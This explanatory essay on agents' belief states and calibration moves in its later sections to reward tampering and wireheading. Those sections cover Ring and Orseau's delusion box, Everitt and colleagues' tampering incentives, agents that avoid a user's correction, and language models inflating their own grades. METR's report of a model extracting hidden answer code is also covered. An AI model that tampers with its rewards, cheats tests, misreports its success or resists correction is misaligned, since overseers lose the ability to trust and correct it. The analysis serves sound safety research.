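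Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for checking manufactured parts, one designed for a machine that is 99 per cent accurate and the other for one that is about 90 per cent accurate. If each machine performs as expected, both policies pass about one bad part in a hundred. However, the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much larger errors in the machine's assumed accuracy. Comparing the policies only on their own models would not reveal this difference.

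Some agents have a partial safeguard. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests agents that add a bonus for expected information to the expected reward. If such an agent overestimates its sensor's accuracy, the bonus still encourages it to look, which makes up for part of the error. The paper concludes that an approximate model is enough, provided the model does not systematically overestimate how informative the sensor is. A robot whose model ignores the possibility of a stuck detector makes that mistake, and looking again with a stuck detector gives it no new information.

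Errors in T can be less serious if the sensor model is correct, because good observations can reduce the error in the belief state after a bad prediction. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, a limit on the total gap between the true belief states and those that an agent computes with an estimated transition model.

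However, more data of another kind may not help. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies agents that learn what people want from the choices people make between alternatives. Extra choices reduce the statistical part of the error bound, but they do not directly reduce the part that comes from wrong belief states. For learned models in general, *Belief-State Engine* concludes that its soundness claim about the real environment is "only as strong as the learned model's fidelity".

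### Beliefs that do not come from Bayes' rule

Now suppose that after every placing movement, the robot's program records that the cup is in the cupboard, as CANPLAN2 does with an action's expected effects. The robot then believes this with probability 1. By the equation for the average belief, it should be only 0.8, the probability that the movement works. The program adds the other 0.2 without any evidence from the kitchen.

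The gap is wider for less reliable methods. If the robot threw the cup at the open cupboard and this worked one time in ten, the program would make the same entry. A planner that compared predicted beliefs would rate throwing as highly as placing, and would prefer throwing if it was quicker. The fault is that the program records the effect as certain. The robot can safely record an expected effect before it looks if it uses the probability that T gives, which is 0.8 for placing and 0.1 for throwing.

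Under Bayes' rule, later evidence can't correct the entry, because a probability of 1 for the cupboard leaves 0 for every other place. The robot therefore has to treat each image of an empty shelf as a camera error.

*Belief Memory* (2026) criticises the memory systems of agents built on language models for a similar reason. These systems draw conclusions from noisy observations, for instance about what a user prefers, and store them as facts without their uncertainty. Discarding uncertainty can also hide a sensor fault. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) concerns computer models that engineers keep updated to match a physical system. A classifier labels the system's condition, and an agent that treats the label as certain may do nothing when a sensor has become noisy. The paper's remedy is to keep a probability for each of four conditions.

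An agent can also break the premise by counting the same evidence twice. After one sighting, the kitchen robot is 0.97 sure that the cup is in the cupboard. If it tells robot2 and later treats robot2's report as a new sighting, the kitchen robot becomes 0.996 sure, although no camera has taken another image.

### Planning as if the robot could choose the reading

The planner of Zhao and colleagues splits a look into two actions, one for each answer, and selects the one with the answer it needs, so it assumes convenient observations. With the 0.9/0.1 detector, such a planner can find a plan for coming to believe almost anything. If the probability that the cup is in the cupboard is 0.01, four positive readings would raise it to 0.985. Looking four times therefore appears to be a complete plan for becoming 0.95 sure that the cup is there, and it may take less effort than fetching the cup.

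All four readings will be positive only about once in 150 attempts. A planner that averaged over the readings would account for this, and for the fact that the robot's chance of ever reaching 0.95 is at most 0.01/0.95, or about one in 95, however long it looks.

If the robot updates its beliefs on the readings it actually gets, this mistake leads to a bad plan but not a false belief. After the first negative reading, the planner makes a new plan, which now needs five positive readings. If the penalty for looking is tiny, the robot may keep looking and replanning and never fetch the cup. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that, under some assumptions, replanning after each step makes the simplified problem equivalent to the original one. Penalizing unlikely observations, as the other planners that assume them do, also makes the robot less likely to keep looking.

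The problem is worse if the program lets the robot choose its readings in reality, by passing positive images to the estimator and discarding the rest. An empty cupboard produces a positive reading in one image out of ten. The robot therefore needs 20 images on average to get two positive readings, which make it 0.988 sure that the cup is there. It will eventually become convinced that any empty cupboard contains the cup, because the estimator treats images that the program selected for their content as if they were the only ones the camera had taken.

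### Can the agent check its own calibration?

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which he gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each day's outcome before his next forecast must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of days a tester makes, as long as he picks each day before its outcome is known. Selecting images by their content violates the corresponding condition.

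The theorem concerns what the forecaster expects, and Dawid draws from it the uncomfortable conclusion that a forecaster who keeps to his original probabilities has to put even a very poor record down to chance. Suppose that every day he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and over many days the maximum exceeds it 80 per cent of the time. By his own probabilities, each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin, so the record gives him no reason to change his forecasts. If he adjusts them to fit the record, he departs from the probabilities he started with.

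Under some technical conditions, a forecaster becomes well calibrated if his model includes the true distribution of the data and his prior doesn't exclude it. A robot can therefore learn that its detector is stuck if it considers stuck detectors possible; otherwise it will explain away every sign of the fault. But Oakes (1985) proved that no prior is "self-calibrating", meaning well calibrated on all possible data. For any forecasting method, one can imagine weather in which it rains on exactly the days when the method gives rain less than a 50% chance.

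The kitchen robot is in a weaker position than the forecaster, because it usually stops without learning whether the cup was there. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that such feedback matters. For a set of similar events whose order is irrelevant, an assessor without feedback expects to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. The robot's successes are not independent, because its detector may be stuck. After five positive readings, a working detector is almost always right and a stuck one is right half the time. The 0.92 figure is an average over many detectors, and no single detector has that success rate.

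Simulation is an incomplete check on the robot's beliefs. A programmer can draw the cup's position from the robot's prior, generate readings from its sensor model, and count how often the resulting beliefs are true. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page by the developers of the statistics program Stan, explains why a correct calculation always passes: its 90 per cent intervals, for example, contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The test can therefore reveal a programming error, but it can't reveal that real detectors stick, because the sensor model leaves that out.

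A better check compares the agent's beliefs with an outside judgement. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) does this for a language model that learns to write its belief state as a list of claims with labels such as "confirmed", "probable" and "doubtful", which stand for probabilities of about 1, 0.75 and 0.25. A second language model judged which claims were true. The labels were underconfident: claims were true more often than their labels implied, though the gap narrowed during training. The paper argues that this is the safer error because an agent that doubts too much keeps gathering evidence, while an overconfident one may act irreversibly on a false belief. The second model can also misjudge claims, which would make the measured gap inaccurate.

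A person could check the kitchen robots' reports by opening the cupboards. Suppose she checks one reported success from each of a hundred robots that don't allow for stuck detectors and stop when positive readings outnumber negative ones by two. By the robots' own figures, about one report should be false. If five of the detectors are stuck, she would find about four false reports.

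## When an agent has a reason to change its beliefs instead of the world

None of the robots behind those false reports gained anything by being wrong. Each was trying to find out where the cup was. A planner or a learning program can also go wrong in another way. It can choose an action *because* the action will make it believe that it has succeeded, whether or not the belief will be true. It then has an incentive to be mistaken, which requires four things together:

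- *Comparison:* the agent, or the process that trains it, compares courses of action by their results.
- *Later score:* the score of a result depends on a belief or signal that the agent will have later.
- *Bypass:* the agent's model or experience includes a way to produce that belief or signal without bringing about the state that it is supposed to indicate.
- *Advantage:* the bypass costs less than doing the task, or scores higher.

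Tampering means changing the process that judges success instead of doing the task. An agent is wireheading when it tampers with its own reward signal or the inputs to it. The name comes from an experiment by Olds and Milner (1954), in which rats pressed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains.

A robot that paints a door white to learn its colour changes the door and ends up with a true belief, so it is not tampering in this sense. If it tapes a photo of a white door over its camera lens and believes what it sees, it has used a bypass.

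### A program, a planner and a learner

The interpreter for a hand-written AgentSpeak program doesn't make this comparison. It picks a plan whose trigger and context condition fit, without predicting what the plan will lead to. Suppose a program has two plans for putting the cup away, one that fetches the cup and one that only adds the mental note `in_cupboard(cup)`. The interpreter may run the plan with the note, perhaps because it comes first in the file, and the robot will then report a false success. The programmer is at fault here, because the interpreter doesn't consider whether adding a note is quicker than driving to the table.

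CANPLAN2 comes closer, because it can look ahead for a plan that ends with the success condition in the belief base. The search may accept a plan from its library that only adds that belief. But it searches for a plan that works, not the one that takes the least effort.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's planner compares plans by cost, and its goal is a condition on a later belief state. But the robot can't plan to reach that goal by distorting its beliefs, because no operator changes the estimator, and looking can't raise a Bayesian robot's belief on average. Adding an operator for taping a photo of a full cupboard over the lens wouldn't change this if the robot's model is correct. The estimator would ignore the images because, under that model, they no longer depend on where the cup is.

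An operator that overwrites the estimator's memory can set the probability that the cup is in the cupboard to 1, and a correct model predicts that the robot will be certain afterwards. If the goal test checks only that memory, this one instruction replaces fetching the cup, placing it and looking, so a planner that minimises cost will choose it. The Bayesian argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that only Bayes' rule changes the belief state. A correct model protects the robot from many mistakes, but it can also help the robot find a way to tamper with its own memory.

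A learning agent can discover a way to change its beliefs instead of the world, even if nobody described one to it. Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward whenever its camera registers the cup in the cupboard. While exploring, it knocks the camera towards a calendar with a picture of crockery, which the camera system mistakes for the cup in the cupboard, so the robot earns the reward at every step. Training then makes the movement that knocked the camera more likely. The robot doesn't need to understand cameras, because the training process compares the rewards that follow different movements.

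A more capable system might discover the bypass by reasoning, without first trying it by accident. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the reward mechanism is outside the agent's environment. An AI may have no chance to tamper with that mechanism during training but later work out that its past rewards came from it.

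### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal learner would do if it could control its own inputs. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical design that considers every computable environment compatible with its experience and needs unlimited computing power. According to the forum wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

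Ring and Orseau place a device, the delusion box, between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent's action aₜ has two parts, a program dₜ for the box and an ordinary action for the environment. If the environment returns the observation oₜᵉ, the agent receives

oₜ = d(aₜ, oₜᵉ)

At first the box leaves every observation unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but it learns by exploring. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence.

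A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Using the box is worth at least P. If r̄ is the average reward that the agent can expect without using the box, refusing to use it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in any world that has no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

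P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 0.56 for an agent with an honest average of 0.2, and 0.83 for one with an honest average of 0.8. An agent that does its job well must be surer that the box exists before using it, but only a perfect honest average would keep it from ever using the box.

Their goal-seeking agent is more like the kitchen robot, but Ring and Orseau define its goal as a condition on observations. The agent earns 1 when it reaches the goal, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. If the robot needs four actions to put the cup away, and a single fake observation would satisfy the condition, it will use the box if P > 2¹⁻⁴, or one in eight, and may use it at lower values of P.

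An agent that earns its score by predicting its observations also uses the box, because it can program the box to produce a sequence it is sure to predict. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns little from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them. They note that the reinforcement learner can replace only its reward and keep the rest of its information, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to block out their real observations. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box isn't necessarily passive. They argue that if the environment can also modify the agent's code, then in a special case the learner's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its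 code intact.

### From action to observation to reward

The delusion box gives an agent complete control of its inputs, but a much smaller fault can give it a reason to change its beliefs instead of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug allows the car to appear to be at its destination without going there, and the car stops driving. The car has found a way to bypass the journey with less effort than driving, whereas a car that had merely been given a false position would have made a mistake.

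They say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn increases the reward it observes. To find such goals, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A₁ is the agent's first action, S₂ the next world state, O₂ the next observation and R₂ the reward. The variable Θ₂ᴼ describes how the observation depends on the features of the world that matter to the task. For the car, it includes how the receiver turns a location into a reading. Two of the paths from action to reward are:

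- *Doing the task:* A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂
- *Tampering with the input:* A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂

Some changes to how an agent's observations depend on the world are harmless, such as when the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes this relationship outside the range the designer intended.

They illustrate the two paths with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but it sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the observation, which stays in view as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. A fifth visit would remove the fakes, so the agent earns the most reward by visiting the tile until all four places in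 its view show diamonds and then going to the goal area, without having to push any real diamonds.

If the diagram has no path from an action through a variable to the reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with that variable, because the action can't affect the reward through it. A path shows only that tampering may be possible. Whether it would benefit the agent depends on costs and probabilities that the diagram leaves out, so Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs.

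The advantage also depends on whether the agent needs the same observations for its work. A robot that covers its only camera can no longer find the cup, so it has a reason to keep the lens clear. If the designer installs a separate camera for scoring, the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function use different observations. A separate camera still helps against mistakes, because its errors are independent of the first camera's.

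A designer could forbid the robot to touch either camera, for example with a `hands-off` goal like those in SADL, but she would have to think of every object that affects the score. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences.

In principle, the reward function could instead examine the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping, which is the best honest way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. They admit that it would be of little use, since a designer who knew the right sequence could program the agent to follow it.

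### Why scoring beliefs can be a remedy

Their other remedy, which follows a proposal by Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. Whether this prevents tampering or encourages it depends on which beliefs determine the reward.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts with an example in which Hibbard cannot see his dogs but is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how the dogs are rather than what he currently sees. Hibbard proposes that an agent should learn a model of its environment and compute the value of a future from the states that the model infers, rather than from the observations.

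In one of his examples, a hidden variable s is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees s through an observation o, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of s. It can override o with a value it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box. During training, the agent overrides o for a step or two and finds that o then returns to its earlier value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so the agent learns to represent s separately.

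An agent that watches s guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, so it averages 0.875. If it always overrides o, it guesses blindly and averages 0.5, so it leaves o alone. If Hibbard had compared the guess with o instead of s, the agent could have set o to match its guess and earned 1 every time.

Hibbard's agent has a reason to observe because it scores higher when it knows s. If the kitchen robot's score is the probability that the cup is in the cupboard, it has no reason to tape a photo over its lens. But it also has no reason to wipe off a smudge, unless a clearer image could change what it does next. Hibbard notes that his own argument has a related limit, since an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations to predict what will happen and so places no extra value on them.

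#### Which model computes the belief

A planner with belief-based rewards simulates possible actions and observations, uses its *present* model to compute what they would imply, and scores the result. A BDI stopping test checks whatever the belief base contains when the test runs. The table applies both methods to the kitchen robot and adds a score based on the camera image alone. The robot knows at the start that the cup is on the table. Each plan ends with a look into the cupboard, and the camera always registers the cup in the photo.

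| Plan | Probability that the last image registers the cup | Probability that the belief base then contains `in_cupboard(cup)` | Average probability, according to the present model, that the cup is in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup away | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Tape a photo of a full cupboard over the lens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the belief as a mental note | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that ranks plans by the camera image they would produce prefers the photo. One that ranks them by what its belief base would later contain prefers either the photo or the mental note to moving the cup. A designer can rule out the mental note by counting only beliefs that come from percepts, but the photo would still work. A robot that judges the outcome of each plan with its present model ranks actually moving the cup highest, because it can predict that the image would come from the photo and that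 the note would not move the cup.

A BDI program that tests its beliefs only to decide when to stop has no incentive to tamper with them. It may gain one if a designer adds a planner or a learning method that uses the same test to measure success.

The remedy also requires the agent to interpret imagined observations with the same model it uses to predict them. Suppose a robot thinks the cup is equally likely to be in the cupboard or on the table. Its planner predicts that the photo will produce an image of the cup, but its estimator treats the image as an ordinary sighting. The planner then calculates that the photo will raise the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.89. In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's design, the planner may use a much rougher model than the estimator, so a designer who adds new operators would need to check for such mismatches.

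### Two claims about belief-based agents

An agent's model may change as it learns, and the agent would then use the new model to plan and score outcomes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model may store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function treats the first number as the probability of state 1, changing the model reverses what the agent tries to do, although nothing else in the world has changed.

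Agents can respond to this *time-inconsistency* (TI) in two ways. A TI-considering agent plans for the possibility that its later self will act on a different model or reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will use its present model and reward function to choose all its later actions.

Another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the difference with a changing reward function. The initial function wrongly rewards rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent passes her. Two further tiles let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

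- A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, and collects both.
- A TI-considering agent that scores the future with its present reward function collects rocks. It avoids the user, because a correction would make its later self stop.
- A TI-ignoring agent with the same scoring rule doesn't avoid the user or change the rewards. After the correction it collects diamonds, as intended.

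The results for belief-based rewards follow the same pattern. A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), while a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning the model and the beliefs it produces affect the world only through the agent's actions.

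Preserving the model isn't always desirable, because the agent may be protecting a mistake. If an engineer discovers that the kitchen robot's detector can stick and wants to install a better sensor model, a TI-considering robot may have a reason to avoid her, because by its present model the extra looks that its later self would take are a waste of time.

A TI-ignoring robot has no reason to resist the engineer, but also no reason to protect its model from accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier paper by Everitt, Filan and others, which found that one type of agent could modify itself harmfully because it was indifferent to the change. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection against accidents matters more than being able to make corrections.

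Privacy is easy to violate in a household. Suppose the owner's phone displays the robot's beliefs, and she recharges the robot only when they include the belief that the cup is in the cupboard. That belief then affects the world without any further action by the robot. A robot that needs power for its next task has a reason to record the belief even if it is false, and even if the robot evaluates future outcomes with its present model.

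#### What the score can read, and what the agent can observe

Claim 9 concerns only the incentive to change the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the task. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from a belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If the function misreads certain belief states, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering them. A designer can read a labelled probability, such as 0.97 for the cupboard, but the belief state may instead be the internal state of a neural network, whose numbers have no labels. The agent has no reason to alter its model, so the relationship between world states and belief states is at least stable, and a designer can study it.

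Observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task. If the owner wants a cup free of bacteria and the robot can only see whether it looks clean, the robot can't tell a sterile cup from a rinsed one. A model can then learn to predict images without representing the difference, and a score based on the model's beliefs can't reward the robot for sterilizing the cup rather than rinsing it. When observations can reveal success, the designer can withhold the reward until the agent's history makes success clear, which gives the agent a reason to seek evidence.

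The grid with the fake diamonds satisfies both requirements. The agent's first observations are accurate, and it can clear its lens later, so recording where the real diamond is helps a model predict observations. A reward function that reads this record correctly can encourage the agent to deliver the real diamond.

Hibbard was cautious about how far his proposal would work. He demonstrated it with examples but didn't prove it for a broad class of agents. Before the agent has learned its model, designers also have to specify what it should value, for instance that a man called John Smith should be healthy. The agent must later find something in the model that matches this description, and it may fail.

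In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This answers the objection for gross errors. However, a robot may handle cups well and still have a wrong model of its own camera, and such errors can go unnoticed for a long time.

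### Objections and later work

*Low impact agency* (2023) reviews proposals for agents that avoid large side effects. It argues that such an agent has an incentive to change its own model until it "believes" that its impact is low, because it must use that model to estimate its impact. The paper considers this incentive even greater than the incentive to tamper with rewards, because changing the model also helps the agent achieve goals in the real world.

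This is right if the agent judges its future impact with whatever model it will have by then. An agent that wants to knock down a wall could edit its model so that walls no longer count, and then expect a low penalty. If it uses its present model, the wall still counts and the edit doesn't lower the penalty. The disagreement therefore seems to be about which model the agent should use, and a designer who doesn't specify this may get the vulnerable version by accident.

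Later researchers have extended the idea of removing a path from action to reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats reward tampering as one case of the more general problem of giving an agent no incentive to control a "delicate" part of the world, such as the reward function or a user's preferences. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks might learn to care for someone, examines two small cases of input tampering, a falsified report and a hidden observation. It measures care by the state of the person who receives it, and calculates how much of the signal can come from reports before the guarantee fails.

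#### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study the incentive both mathematically and in an experiment. They consider a POMDP in which the reward depends only on observations and is never more than 1. Their result has three conditions:

- One action always produces an expected reward of 1 by manipulating the observation.
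- No honest action has an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

An agent that always manipulates and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it takes one honest action and then does the best it can, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so the best policy is to manipulate at every step. A larger γ, meaning a more patient agent, doesn't change this, since γ cancels out. The conditions are hard to meet in practice, because covering a camera takes effort and an owner may notice.

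A language model that grades its own work can easily manipulate the grade by writing a high number. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the reward came from an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

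When Llama's grades of its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' external score stayed at about 0.05. When the external score determined the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't.

When the grade was separated from the reward, the models gained nothing from a high grade but still held mistaken beliefs, so the 0.55 is ordinary overconfidence. The additional 0.37 comes from the incentive. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the models showed almost no overconfidence without the incentive but still inflated their grades with it. Mistral continued to do the arithmetic fairly well, at 0.75, while giving itself grades that were too high.

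The experiment tested two fairly small models on the simplest form of tampering, writing a high grade. It also doesn't show that either model planned to deceive anyone, because training reinforced high grades. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for a more capable model, which could give itself high grades to influence whether people deploy it.

The rule for judging success can change a measurement of a current model by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and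 it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, and if METR discards the cheating attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Reading a hidden answer leaves the judging process unchanged, so it isn't tampering in the strict sense, but a test that checks only the final answer can't distinguish it from doing the task.
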